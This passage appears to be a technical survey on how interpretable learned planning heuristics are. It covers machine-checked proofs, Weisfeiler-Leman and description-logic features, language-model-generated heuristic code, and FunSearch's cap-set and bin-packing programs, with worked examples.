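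### A machine-checked proof for the lift

Abdulaziz and colleagues set out to replace such hand proofs with machine-checked ones. They used Isabelle/HOL, an interactive theorem prover, in which a person supplies the main steps of a proof and the software fills in routine steps and checks the whole. Their example is a Miconic heuristic that assigns every passenger to one of five tiers:

| Weight | Passenger's situation | What moves the passenger to a better tier |
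|---|---|---|
| 5 | waiting, lift at another floor | the lift arrives |
| 4 | waiting, lift at the same floor | boarding |
| 3 | aboard, lift not at the destination | the lift reaches the destination |
| 2 | aboard, lift at the destination | leaving |
| 1 | served | nothing, the trip is over |

The heuristic is the sum of all passengers' weights. With p passengers, it starts at no more than 5p and ends at p, so a search that lowers it at every step takes at most 4p steps. The final value does not have to be zero, because hill climbing does not need goal awareness.

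An action lowers this sum if at least one passenger moves to a better tier, nobody moves to a worse one and nobody enters the tiers from outside. The argument also requires the tiers to be mutually exclusive, because otherwise a passenger could count twice. Abdulaziz and colleagues proved this as a general theorem for weighted counts, in about 500 lines of Isabelle. A proof for a particular domain must still show that every alive state has a suitable action, which they call a witness action.

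Moving the lift needs care because it affects many passengers at once. Suppose two people are waiting at the lift's floor and it leaves to fetch a third person elsewhere. The third person's weight falls from 5 to 4, but the weights of the two left behind each rise from 4 to 5, so the sum rises by one. Similarly, if the lift leaves a floor where passengers are due to get off, their weights rise from 2 to 3. The lift may therefore leave only when nobody at its floor is waiting or due to get off.

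A case split takes care of this:

1. If someone is waiting at the lift's floor, the witness action is to let that person board.
2. If nobody is waiting there but someone aboard has arrived, it is to let that person leave.
3. If neither applies but someone is aboard, it is to take that person to the destination. Everyone else who is affected, such as people waiting at the new floor, also moves to a better tier.
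4. If nobody unserved is aboard but someone is waiting elsewhere, it is to go to that person's floor.
5. If all four of these tiers are empty, everyone has been served and the state is a goal.

The software automated much of the work. It translated the domain and the heuristic into Isabelle definitions and proved that the heuristic has finitely many features and repeats none. Isabelle's general proof search proved that the tiers are exclusive, but it may fail in other domains because exclusivity is undecidable in the full logic. A single automated method then proved, in every case, that the witness action moves somebody to a better tier and nobody to a worse one.

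A person had to choose the witness action in each case, including its passenger and floor, prove that the action is possible there, and combine the cases at the end. Language models have since done this kind of work for heuristics written as code, in the Lean proofs of Pereira and colleagues.

The proof also relies on unproved statements. Some can legitimately be assumed because they define which tasks belong to the domain, for instance that each passenger has exactly one origin and one destination. Ten others are invariants, which remain true whatever actions the lift takes. The framework assumed these, and Abdulaziz and colleagues expected them to be easy to prove.

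One of the ten assumed invariants is that no served passenger is aboard. This appears to be false, because the loophole in the boarding action lets a served passenger return to the lift. The loophole does not break the five-tier heuristic, whose lowest tier includes served passengers whether or not they are aboard. But a proof checker accepts anything that follows from a false assumption, so the result needs either a proof of the invariants or an argument that does not use this one.

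The framework has covered only Miconic, which took thousands of lines of Isabelle, many of them generated by scripts. The framework also accepts only heuristics with exclusive tiers and no negative weights. The learned formula published in 2019 has two negative weights and no such tiers, although the paper describes its heuristic as one that the 2019 learning method computed. The paper's heuristic, with its five tiers, more closely resembles the hand-designed heuristic for Logistics, which has twelve.

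## When do fixed features stop being transparent?

The heuristics proved correct so far have at most a dozen features, each describable in a few words. But a weighted sum can have thousands of features that no person chose. In *Return to Tradition*, Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux (2024) learned such sums with Weisfeiler-Leman features, which count patterns in a graph of the state. They also tried to explain one of the resulting heuristics, so their work is a good test of whether people can understand a linear model over fixed features.

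### Counting colours in a graph

The graph has a node for each object and a node for each fact that appears in the state or the goal. Edges connect each fact to its objects and record each object's position in the fact, so that "a on b" differs from "b on a". Every node starts with a colour, which is a label. All objects share one colour. A fact's colour gives its type, such as "on", and whether it is an achieved goal, an open goal or a true fact that isn't a goal.

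The Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm then recolours the nodes in rounds. Each new colour encodes the node's old colour and the colours and positions of all its neighbours, so two nodes get the same new colour only if all of these match. Each feature is the number of times one colour occurs, and there is a feature for every starting colour and every colour produced in a later round.

Suppose a Blocksworld state has block a on block b and b on the table, as the goal requires. If we leave out the facts about which blocks are clear and whether the hand is empty, the graph has four nodes. The brackets show the object's position in the fact.

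| Node | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a | 1 | 4 = 1 with neighbour 2 (first) | 8 = 4 with neighbour 6 (first) |
| Block b | 1 | 5 = 1 with neighbours 2 (second) and 3 (first) | 9 = 5 with neighbours 6 (second) and 7 (first) |
| "a on b" | 2 | 6 = 2 with neighbours 1 (first) and 1 (second) | 10 = 6 with neighbours 4 (first) and 5 (second) |
| "b on the table" | 3 | 7 = 3 with neighbour 1 (first) | 11 = 7 with neighbour 5 (first) |

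Colour 1 occurs twice and every other colour once, so the state becomes a list of eleven numbers. A person has to trace a colour back to find out what it means. For example, colour 5 belongs to an object that takes part in an achieved "on the table" goal and is the lower block in an achieved "on" goal. It therefore counts blocks that are correctly on the table and have the correct block on top.

Even this tiny example contains duplicates. Colour 9 marks the same blocks as colour 5 one round later, and colour 11 marks the table facts of those blocks, so all three have the same count in every state. A block's colour can also change when a different block moves. If a were on the table instead, b would be in the same place but would have a different colour in every round from round 1 onwards. Only three of the eleven colours would still occur.

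### Reading 10,444 weights

Chen and colleagues ran four rounds on small tasks from the 2023 planning competition and fitted the weights to the true remaining costs along lowest-cost plans. The number of features ranged from 108 in Miconic to 23,202 in Rovers. The Blocksworld heuristic has 10,444 features, far too many for it to be simulatable in Lipton's sense.

To explain that heuristic, Chen and colleagues looked for groups of features with identical values in all training states. The learning method had given the features in each group equal weights. They traced the colours of one group back to the start and found that its four features all count blocks that are correctly on the table with the correct block on top. The four weights add to −1.76, the largest total of any group. The researchers conclude that the heuristic rewards states with such blocks because blocks correctly on the table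 don't have to move.

This explanation is sensible, but it covers only four of the 10,444 features. It also depends on finding the four as a group, since each weight is only −0.44 and someone sorting the features one by one could easily overlook them. Placing such a block also changes the counts of many other colours, so 1.76 is not the number of actions it saves.

Some groups exist only because the training set is finite. Chen and colleagues give the example of training tasks in which the blocks correctly on the table are exactly those with the correct block on top. "Correctly on the table" and "correctly on the table with the correct block on top" then have equal counts, although they mean different things. If each has a weight of −1, every such block lowers the value by 2 in training. In a new task, a block correctly on the table without the correct block on top lowers the value by only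 1, and nothing in the training data supports that amount.

New tasks can also contain colours that never occurred in training, and the heuristic ignores them. Chen (2025), in *Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Planning*, gives the example of a node with six neighbours when no training node had more than five. The Blocksworld training tasks have at most 29 blocks, while the test tasks have up to 488. The weights alone don't show how much of a large task the heuristic will ignore.

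### Why correlated features make single weights misleading

If two features always have the same value, the data determine only the sum of their weights. Weights of −1 and −1 give the same predictions as −2 and 0, or 50 and −52. Penalising the sum of squared weights favours the equal split, because 1 + 1 is less than 4. Penalising the sum of absolute values does not separate −1 and −1 from −2 and 0, because both total 2.

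Weisfeiler-Leman features are always linked in this way, because each round splits the colours of the previous one. In the example, the count of colour 1 is the sum of the counts of colours 4 and 5. As with the truck and package weights, subtracting an amount from the weight of colour 1 and adding it to the weight of each colour that replaces it leaves every value unchanged, as long as the training set included all those replacement colours.

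Features that are merely similar cause much the same trouble. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (Sharma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to combinations of features that barely vary in the data. If two features have equal variance and correlation ρ, the ordinary least squares estimate of the sum of their weights has variance proportional to 1/(1 + ρ), and the estimate of the difference has variance proportional to 1/(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.99, the difference has 199 times the variance of the sum. Refitting on a new training sample can therefore reverse the sign of a weight while hardly changing the predictions.

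One of their datasets describes 21,263 superconducting materials with 81 features. Many of these features are nearly the same, such as different kinds of average of one property. Similar features can receive large weights with opposite signs, even when the model predicts well on new data. Penalising large weights reduces the problem, but Sharma and colleagues warn that the pattern of weights can then depend on the strength of the penalty, even when accuracy barely changes.

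A feature can also have a large weight without containing any information about the target. In an example from *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), one feature is a signal plus a disturbance, x₁ = s + d, and the other is the disturbance alone, x₂ = d. The formula x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly, so x₂ has as large a weight as x₁. In a medical example from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, yet a model may need age to correct for the normal blood pressure at each age. The weight on age is then correct, but a reader who took it as a measure of importance could wrongly conclude that age is related to the disease.

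### Smaller models plan better

Planners may not need such large models. Chen's 2025 study tested 1,152 combinations of settings on 900 tasks from ten domains, with a limit of one minute per run. The best combination used one round and solved 447 tasks, while the original four-round settings solved 398. More elaborate versions of the algorithm, which can tell more graphs apart, solved at most 314.

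The best combination also ignored how often each colour occurs among a node's neighbours, which reduces the number of colours. It pruned features with a method from *Effective Data Generation and Feature Selection in Learning for Planning* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which removes features that duplicate others on the training states and those that rarely appear.

This is good for transparency because, after one round, each colour covers only an object and its facts or a fact and its objects, so a single sentence can describe it. Sums can be shorter and simpler without hurting performance. However, Chen attributes the result to faster evaluation and did not test whether people understand the smaller models. Among models trained by the same method, size and the number of solved tasks were only weakly correlated overall. Blocksworld, the domain of the published explanation, is an exception.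 The best unpruned models with two or three rounds solved 66 of its 90 tasks, while the best model with one round solved 50.

Pruning can also leave a feature that looks clear but is the wrong one. If the training states do not distinguish "correctly on the table" from "correctly on the table with the correct block on top", pruning may keep either one. In addition, the best combination was trained only to rank states, so its weights do not estimate numbers of actions.

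### Long formulas

Heuristics with description-logic features have far fewer terms, but a single term can be hard to read. The hand-designed Blocksworld heuristic has four features, two of which depend on the set of well-placed blocks. *Generalized Potential Heuristics for Classical Planning* builds this set in steps. In the formulas, ⊔ is the union of two sets, ∀R.C contains the objects that R relates only to members of C, and "on = on_G" contains the blocks that are on the same block now as in the goal.

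| Set | Formula | Meaning | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| B₁ | ontable_G ⊓ ontable | correctly on the table | 3 |
| B₂ | (∃on_G.⊤) ⊓ (on = on_G) | on their target block | 6 |
| B₃ | ¬(ontable_G ⊔ ∃on_G.⊤) | without a target position | 5 |
| B₄ | B₁ ⊔ B₂ ⊔ B₃ | what is directly below fits the goal | 16 |
| B₅ | ∀on_G⁻¹.(on = on_G) | what is directly above fits the goal | 6 |
| B₆ | B₄ ⊓ ∀on⁺.(B₄ ⊓ B₅) | well-placed | 43 |
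| B₇ | holding ⊓ ∃on_G.(clear ⊓ B₆) | held, with the target ready | 49 |

Every line is short because people chose useful intermediate sets and named them. B₆ written out in full contains the 16 symbols of B₄ twice. An automatic learner that enumerates formulas would return the full formula, and the reader would have to rediscover the intermediate sets.

Francès and colleagues acknowledge that their learned heuristics are sometimes less obvious than the hand-designed ones and that it is unclear how to optimise for interpretability. Minimising the total number of symbols seems to help, but their method can still find several different heuristics with the same total for the same domain.

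### What no choice of weights can express

A given set of features cannot express some properties, whatever the weights. The standard Gripper file is written for a single robot, so it does not record which gripper belongs to which robot. With several robots, no feature can then combine a robot's location with what it carries. The hand-designed heuristic needs the number of balls carried in the target room, which requires a relation that the standard file lacks.

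In VisitAll, the hand-designed heuristic is k times the number of unvisited places plus the distance to the nearest one. Suppose k is 3, the robot is next to an unvisited place, and the next nearest unvisited place is five steps beyond it. Visiting the adjacent place raises the heuristic value by −3 + (5 − 1) = 1, so hill climbing will not make that move. The weight k has to be at least as large as the greatest distance on the map, and no fixed number is large enough for every map. Multiplying the number of unvisited places by the total number of places solves this, but the product has to be a feature itself.

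No weighted sum of this kind can give an unsolvable state its correct value, which is infinite, because a sum of finitely many finite terms is always finite. The Spanner heuristic can steer a search away from dead ends, but it cannot detect that a task was unsolvable from the start. That would require a separate function for recognising unsolvable states.

Weisfeiler-Leman features also fail to distinguish some tasks, as in this example adapted from *Return to Tradition*. Anna and Ben must each send the other a message, and messages travel only along existing lines. In the first task, a line leads from each person to the other, so two actions are enough. In the second, each line leads back to the person it starts from, so the task is unsolvable. In the graphs of both tasks, each person is at the start of one line, at the end of one line and in the same two open goals. All colour counts are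 therefore the same, and every weighted sum of them gives both tasks the same value. Description logic can distinguish these two tasks, but not some others that Weisfeiler-Leman features can, because it breaks relations between three objects into relations between two.

### Features supplied by experts

Defenders of fixed features can reply that people can inspect, remove or add a feature without rewriting the rest. De Graaff, Corrêa and Pommerening built a tool for this in *Concept Languages as Expert Input for Generalized Planning*. An expert supplies features that seem important, and a mixed integer program finds the weights. If no weights make the heuristic descending and dead-end avoiding in the training states, the program minimises the total violation. The tool then shows the five worst states with their successors, and the expert adds features to deal with them.

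This worked well in simple domains. In VisitAll, suppose an expert starts with the number of unvisited places. The tool then shows states in which the robot has visited only the places around it, which suggests adding the distance to the nearest unvisited place. The tool cannot discover that k depends on the map, but an expert who notices this can add the product. In Logistics, the process led to the twelve features that the 2019 automatic search could not find.

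TERMES, a domain in which a robot builds structures taller than itself from blocks, was much harder. The researchers added features in seven stages, up to 18, and awarded up to one point per task, with more for searches that evaluated fewer states. With two features and weights fitted to the true costs, the heuristic scored 5.11. With 16 or more features, it scored 0, less than the 0.05 of a search without a heuristic. The violations on the training states generally decreased as features were added, so the training results did not indicate the drop in score.

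De Graaff and colleagues had expected the program to give misleading features a weight of zero, but it did not. One reason was that no plan in the training tasks ended with placing a block, which biased the weights. They also used FF, an established general-purpose heuristic, as a feature. FF alone scored 9.58. Adding seven of the expert features raised the score to 10.72, but adding all 18 lowered it to 2.70. Because the features are named, an expert can drop the other eleven and fit the weights again, which is an advantage. But knowing what every feature meant did not enable the researchers to predict that adding those eleven would lower the score.

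## How are heuristics learned as code, and what does the code gain?

A learner with fixed features can only use what those features measure, whereas a language model that writes a program can define new measurements. Researchers use two main procedures to find good programs. In sampling, the model writes many programs independently, and the one that does best on training tasks becomes the heuristic. In evolution, researchers put the best programs so far back into the prompt, and the model writes variations on them.

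### Sampling

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, apply sampling to one planning domain at a time:

1. The prompt contains the PDDL file of the domain, the smallest and largest training tasks, example heuristics for two other domains, relevant code from the planner and a checklist.
2. The model answers the same prompt 25 times, each time with a complete Python heuristic.
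3. Greedy best-first search runs with each candidate on the training tasks.
4. The candidate that solves the most training tasks becomes the heuristic for the whole domain. The planner then uses it on new tasks without calling the language model again.

The search produces the plan, not the language model, so a poor heuristic can slow the search, but any action sequence it returns still reaches the goal. The score in step 4 counts solved tasks, so a candidate gains nothing from being short, clear or provably admissible.

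### Code against Weisfeiler-Leman features

Corrêa and colleagues tested five models from Google and DeepSeek on eight domains of the 2023 planning competition, with 90 test tasks each. The other two domains, Ferry and Satellite, use a PDDL feature that the researchers' planner does not support. The best heuristics came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. The researchers compared these heuristics with a model learned over Weisfeiler-Leman features, the colour counts that Chen, Trevizan and Thiébaux introduced.

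| Domain | Tasks solved with Python code | Tasks solved with Weisfeiler-Leman features |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 66 | 72 |
| Childsnack | 22 | 31 |
| Floortile | 4 | 2 |
| Miconic | 90 | 90 |
| Rovers | 32 | 37 |
| Sokoban | 30 | 38 |
| Spanner | 70 | 73 |
| Transport | 59 | 28 |
| Total | 373 | 371 |

The code solved slightly more tasks in total, but the features did better in five domains and the code in only two. The code is ahead only because of Transport, a domain in which trucks of limited capacity deliver packages. In the other seven domains combined, the features solved 343 tasks and the code solved 314.

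The code was at a disadvantage, however, because it ran in Pyperplan, a simple planner written in Python, while the competing heuristics ran in highly optimised C++. The established FF heuristic shows the effect of this difference. FF estimates cost by finding a plan for a simplified task in which actions never make a fact false, and using that plan's cost. With FF, Pyperplan solved 243 of the 720 tasks, about 50 fewer than a C++ planner with the same heuristic. The generated code may therefore give better guidance per state than the totals suggest. The final version of *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* reports that it does in some domains, where searches with the code expanded fewer states than searches with the established heuristics.

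The two learners in the experiment also differ in the information available to them. The Weisfeiler-Leman learner has only its training tasks, whereas a language model was probably trained on text about Blocksworld and Sokoban and can use the meaning of words such as "truck" and "capacity". Some of the code's success may come from this knowledge rather than from the freedom to write loops.

The choice of language model made a large difference. Heuristics from the other four models solved between 220 and 343 tasks in total, a much larger spread than the gap between code and features. A model with a higher total could still do worse in a particular domain. In Childsnack, a domain about making and serving sandwiches, a heuristic from one of the other models solved 55 tasks, while DeepSeek R1's solved 22.

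### Evolution

Sampling throws away 24 of the 25 candidates, along with any good ideas in them. Evolutionary search is designed to reuse those ideas. Gestrin and Seipp (2026) point out in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* that this kind of search is older than language models. Researchers evolved planning heuristics in 2001 and heuristics for logic problems in 2008, but their programs could only combine pieces from a fixed language or grammar. FunSearch, the system behind the bin packing program c14, removed this restriction by letting a language model rewrite ordinary code. Evolution of Heuristics (2024) and AlphaEvolve (2025) took the same approach.

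Gestrin and Seipp used evolution for a more ambitious goal than a heuristic for one domain. They wanted a single C++ program that works in any domain, as FF does. Each round of their search has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent program from an archive and one of three language models at random. The model receives the parent, the three best programs in the same archive with their scores, and a description of the planner's programming interface.
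2. The system compiles the new program and runs it on a minimal problem.
3. If this fails, a model receives the error message and tries to repair the program, up to four times.
4. Greedy best-first search runs with the program on up to 100 training tasks from ten domains.
5. The program goes into the archive, a grid that sorts heuristics by how fast they are and how few states the search has to evaluate with them. Each cell keeps only the program with the highest score.

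The grid stops one type of heuristic from taking over too early. A slow but accurate heuristic doesn't compete with a fast but rough one, so both remain available as parents. Three archives develop side by side and periodically exchange their best programs. A full run took 320 rounds and cost $16 to $33 on average, depending on how much reasoning the models did.

The score combines the number of solved tasks with speed. If a task has a time limit of T seconds and the search solves it in t seconds, with t between 1 and T, the program receives

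0.25 + 0.75 · (1 − log t / log T).

The time limit for each training task is 30 seconds or 1.3 times FF's solving time, whichever is longer, and a failure scores 0. With a 30-second limit, a task scores 1 point if the search takes one second or less, 0.49 if it takes ten seconds and 0.25 if it only just finishes. The final score is the average over all training tasks.

This formula does not reward clarity or provable properties. The prompt even tells the models that the heuristic need not be admissible and encourages them to take risks with unusual ideas.

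### New programs and old ideas

On 720 test tasks from eight domains outside the training set, the best evolved heuristic solved 368. The best of 19 established heuristics solved 352, and FF solved 350. This task set differs from the one used in the comparison with Weisfeiler-Leman features, because Ferry and Satellite replace Sokoban and Transport. The best evolved heuristic and the best established one were each chosen from about twenty heuristics by their results on these same test tasks, so a lead of 16 tasks is encouraging but not decisive.

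The winner was a variant of FF that adds two penalties to the usual FF value. One applies when several actions in the simplified plan change the same variable, and it doubles if that variable appears in the goal. The other applies to each goal that the state does not yet satisfy. This run started from a heuristic that gives no guidance, and FF did not appear in the prompts. Gestrin and Seipp conclude that the language models had memorised FF, which is a well-known algorithm.

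In other runs, evolution started from FF. The strongest program from these runs returns the same values as FF, only faster. It solved 352 tasks, two more than FF. Such a program contains no new planning idea, but a reader who knows FF already understands most of it.

Two other programs the researchers highlight appear to be new. They ignore FF's simplified plans and estimate how many steps each goal variable needs to reach its required value. They solved 333 and 306 tasks, fewer than FF. The one that solved 306 had the highest training score of all the evolved programs, so the training score is an imperfect guide to performance in new domains.

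### What a program can do that a fixed sum cannot

The program that solved 333 tasks shows how code goes beyond a weighted sum. Gestrin and Seipp summarise its calculation in pseudocode, which looks roughly like this in Python:

```python
h = h_max = u = 0
for g in unsatisfied_goals:
    d = distance[g][state[g]]
    if d == infinity:
        return DEAD_END
    h += d * (1 + level[g]) * (1 + weight[g] / 4) + deps[g]
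    h_max = max(h_max, d)
    u += 1 + level[g]
return h + h_max + 2 * max_level + 2 * u
```

The loop visits every goal variable that does not yet have its required value. The table `distance` gives the estimated cost of changing the variable to that value, and the other tables describe how the variables depend on each other.

The tables don't change within a task, so what each variable adds to `h` and `u` depends only on its current value. Without the dead-end test and the maximum, the program would be a constant plus a potential heuristic over single facts. Someone could then, in principle, print its weights as a table, as with the truck and the package.

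If a goal variable can no longer reach its required value, the program reports a dead end, which no weighted sum can do. The program also takes a maximum, which makes the effect of one variable depend on the others. For example, if one goal is ten steps away and another is three, bringing the second one closer leaves `h_max` unchanged.

The third is how the program obtains its numbers. Before the search starts, it runs Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, on a graph of each goal variable's values. It then adds approximate costs for the conditions that each change requires and repeats the calculation, at most three times. The weights in a weighted sum have to come from outside it, but this program calculates new ones for every task in every domain.

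Programs can also store information during a calculation and use it later. The evolved FF variant marks each variable that an action in the simplified plan changes, then adds a penalty the next time that variable changes. Loops can replace long formulas. For example, a program can find the well-placed blocks in Blocksworld by going down each tower and comparing every block with its target position.

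This freedom can produce slow heuristics, which is a problem because a search may call its heuristic millions of times. In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics*, Tuisov, Vernik and Shleyfman report that Anthropic's models included route-finding algorithms about half the time when writing heuristics for TPP, a purchasing domain. These heuristics looked sensible but were so slow that the search ran out of time after a few thousand expansions, even on medium-sized tasks. Simple heuristics based on grid distance solved 16 of the 20 tasks.

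### Numeric planning

TPP is one of 18 domains in that study, all of which involve numbers such as fuel, money or position. The researchers wrote a Rust program for each domain that generates successors and tests for the goal, and the language model added a heuristic, also in Rust. The system uses no training tasks and no score. It generates up to ten heuristics for a task, gives each one minute of the ten available, and stops when one of them leads to a plan. The ten minutes include the time the language model takes to write the code.

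With GPT-4.1, this method solved 247 of 360 tasks, while the best single domain-independent heuristic solved 217. But the generated heuristics had up to ten attempts at each task. With only the first program that compiled, the method solved 207, so the evidence doesn't show that a single generated heuristic is better than a single established one. A portfolio that divided its time among six established heuristics solved 295, although its designers had chosen those six based on their results on the same tasks.

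The results varied between domains. In one of two sailing domains, the generated heuristics solved all 20 tasks, while the best established heuristic solved one. In one of two domains about counters, they solved 4, while the established heuristic solved 15. Tuisov and colleagues suspect that unclear variable names and goals explain some of the weak results. This weakness would be specific to language models, because counting colours in a graph works equally well whatever the predicates are called.

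The generated programs often contain weighted sums of their own. According to the researchers, they tend to add up several penalties with "guessed coefficients", which the model chooses without fitting them to data as a linear program or a regression would. Showing the model the specific task lowered the number of solved tasks from 247 to 225, although it could in theory have improved the guesses.

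A clearer gain is that code also works where PDDL does not, whereas a learner that builds description-logic features needs a PDDL file. In one such domain, the planner has to combine numbers by arithmetic until it produces a large enough twin prime, a prime that differs by two from another prime. Another is a version of Pacman with predictable ghosts. GPT-4.1's heuristics solved 18 of 20 twin-prime tasks and 16 of 20 Pacman tasks. A simple distance measure that the researchers programmed by hand solved 20 and 14, so being able to write any program did not always lead to a better heuristic.

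### Hierarchical planning

In hierarchical planning, the planner starts with a list of abstract tasks, such as "deliver the sample", and repeatedly replaces them with smaller ones until only executable actions remain. A heuristic must therefore account for the pending tasks as well as the current state. In 2026, Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues adapted the sampling method to this setting in *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*. Each of nine language models wrote 20 Python heuristics per domain. The system tried them on the smallest planning task in the domain and kept the one for which the search expanded the fewest nodes.

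The best generated heuristics solved 131 of 139 tasks, compared with 134 for the best configuration of PANDA, the strongest established planner in the study. They solved five more tasks than PANDA in total across three domains but eight fewer in Robot, where they ran out of time. They needed fewer nodes than PANDA on 104 of the 125 tasks that both solved. That figure, however, uses the best result for each task from five language models and three search algorithms, and a user would not know in advance which combination to choose. The heuristics from Claude Opus 4 alone also solved 131 tasks.

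Of 780 candidate programs, 361 failed the first test because of errors or timeouts. Another 72 passed it but failed on every benchmark task. In 60 of these cases, the code treated the state as a set or some other structure, although the planner stores it as a single integer, as described in the prompt. Four of the nine models produced a working heuristic in only one of the six domains. A weighted sum avoids this type of failure because the planner's code evaluates it and the learner supplies only numbers.

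### Asking for a property and checking it

Meneguzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their selection method "does not reward interpretability". It doesn't reward guarantees of admissibility either. They prompt the models to find two or three admissible lower bounds and take the maximum, which never overestimates if the bounds are correct. Even so, the selection only counts nodes, so a program that sometimes overestimates wins if it leads to a quicker search.

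A numeric score also gives the model little help with repairs. Knowing that a heuristic solves 40 of 50 training tasks does not explain what went wrong in the other ten. Pereira and colleagues therefore replaced the score with a test of the direct property, which is enough for hill climbing to reach the goal. When a program fails, the model receives the state where it failed, the values of that state and its successors, and all its earlier attempts. The system stops testing at the first failure, so it spends little time on bad candidates.

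Over three runs in each of ten domains, this method needed an average of 3.4 programs per run, while the sampling method always used 25. Four domains needed two or fewer on average. Sokoban and Floortile were the hardest, averaging nine and eight. The first prompt was the same as in the sampling method and did not mention the direct property, so any later improvement in that property came from the counterexamples and repair instructions. A program also passes a training task if the test finds no failure within 30 seconds.

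## Can people understand a heuristic by reading its code?

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) says that the programs FunSearch finds "tend to be more interpretable than raw solutions". A raw solution is only the answer, such as a long list of points, with no hint of how to find it. Almost any short program is easier to understand than that, so the claim is a modest one. FunSearch also favours shorter programs when it chooses which ones to put back into the prompt, which slightly encourages clearer programs.

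### The best case: cap sets

A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, where no three of the points lie on a line, including lines that wrap around the edges. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four of the nine points. In eight dimensions, the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest known cap set had 496 until FunSearch found one with 512.

FunSearch evolved a priority function, as in bin packing. The function scores every point, and a fixed loop keeps adding the highest-scoring point that does not complete a line. When the researchers read the winning function, they noticed that the score depends on whether a point's i-th entry from the start matches its i-th entry from the end. They called such a match a reflection, simplified the program by hand and arrived at an explicit construction of the 512 points. In a keynote, Romera Paredes (2024)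 quotes the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, a co-author of the FunSearch paper, as saying that "this idea of classifying by number of reflections is novel".

Reading the code helped again with admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones. One program raised the lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets from 2.2180 to 2.2184. Its code treats the twelve coordinates as four groups of three, and the researchers confirmed that the set stays the same when the coordinates rotate within each group. They used this symmetry to build larger sets, which raised the bound to 2.2202.

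These are real gains in understanding, but cap sets suit the method unusually well. A cap set is one fixed object that anyone can check, and the program only has to construct it. A packing heuristic is applied to a new situation with every item, and its quality depends on thousands of decisions that affect each other.

### c12: eleven branches and two thresholds

Herrmann and Pallez examined FunSearch's packing programs. They found c12 the easiest to understand. FunSearch evolved it for bins of capacity 150 and items with whole-number sizes spread evenly from 20 to 100. The program's score depends only on the space that would remain in the bin after the item goes in.

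| Space left | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 |
| 6 or 7 | 1 |
| 8 or 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 to 12 | 0.95 |
| 13 to 15 | 0.97 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.98 |
| 22 or more | 0.99 |

In the earlier example, three open bins have 45, 30 and 60 units free, and the item has size 28. The item would leave 17, 2 and 32 units free, so the bins score 0.98, 4 and 0.99. It would leave 122 units free in an unused bin, which also scores 0.99. The second bin has the highest score, so the heuristic chooses it, as BestFit would.

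If the second bin had 40 units free instead of 30, the item would leave 12 units there and the bin would score 0.95. BestFit would still use this bin, but c12 would use the third bin, which ties with the unused bins at 0.99 and comes before them in the list. If the third bin had only 48 units free, it would score 0.98, and c12 would open a new bin even though the item fits in all three open ones.

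A reader can work out how c12 behaves from the example alone. An unused bin is always available and always scores 0.99, so c12 never chooses a bin with a lower score. As a result, it never leaves between 8 and 21 units in a bin. The differences among the scores 0.9, 0.95, 0.97 and 0.98 have no effect, and five of the code's eleven branches can be removed without changing any decision. The simplified rule has two thresholds. If the item would leave at most 7 units in some bin, c12 puts it in one of the tightest such bins. Otherwise, it uses the first bin that would have more than 21 units left.

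Herrmann and Pallez tested a smoothed version of this rule that uses BestFit below the lower threshold and FirstFit above the upper one. The smoothed version used as many bins as c12 on 68.8 percent of the test instances, and the difference was always less than two bins.

The rule works because no item is smaller than 20. A bin with 15 units left can never take another item, so that space is wasted. It is better to leave at most 7 units, or enough room for another item. With 500 items, c12 uses about 2 percent fewer bins than BestFit on average. With fewer than 90 items it does worse than BestFit, because some of the bins it leaves half-empty for later items never fill up.

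A reader therefore needs to know that the list of bins always includes unused ones and that no item is smaller than 20. Neither fact is in the function, although the number 20 appears in one of the five useless branches.

c12 is the easiest of these programs to understand because it is a table of scores for ranges of one measurement. Anyone could rewrite it as a weighted sum of yes-or-no features, one for each range, so although FunSearch was free to write any program, it produced something close to the older weighted-feature form.

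### c14: three lines and a neighbour

The second program, c14, is for bins of capacity 100 and item sizes from a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve under which about nine in ten items here have sizes between 20 and 70. Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *Interpretability of LLM-evolved heuristics*, a set of workshop slides, print the code in full. With clearer variable names it looks like this:

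```python
def c14(size, free):
    score = (free - max(free))**2 / size + free**2 / size**2 + free**2 / size**3
    score[free > size] *= -1
    score[1:] -= score[:-1]
    return score
```

Here `free` lists the free space of every bin that has room for the item. The first line calculates, for an item of size s and a bin with b units free,

f(b) = (b − c)²/s + b²/s² + b²/s³,

where c is the largest free space in the list, which is 100 as long as there is an unused bin. The value is high for a nearly full bin and falls almost all the way as the bin gets emptier. The next line makes it negative for every bin except those that the item would fill exactly. If the function stopped there, a reader could describe it in one sentence: use a perfect fit if there is one, and otherwise almost always open a new bin. That would be a terrible packing rule.

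The next line subtracts the score of the preceding bin in the list from each bin's score. A bin now scores well if it is nearly empty, if the bin before it is nearly full, or both. The order of the list has no obvious connection with good packing, but it can determine where an item goes. For example, an item of size 28 could arrive when the same three open bins are listed in either of two orders.

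| Free space, in list order | Scores of the open bins | Score of the first unused bin | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 30, 60 | −111, −65, 114 | 49 | the bin with 60 free |
| 60, 30, 45 | −62, −114, 65 | 98 | a new bin |

Anyone with a calculator can work out such a decision, so c14 is simulatable in Lipton's sense when there are only a handful of bins. But the arithmetic doesn't reveal any pattern across thousands of items, and Herrmann and Pallez report that they could get no further than this line by reading the code.

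The researchers then turned to experiments. Because c14 tends to favour empty bins, they compared each of its decisions on 50,000 items with the one WorstFit would have made. When neither rule opened a new bin, the two usually chose the same bin. But c14 often opened a new bin when an open one had enough room. In those cases, WorstFit would usually have left less than about 20 units of space.

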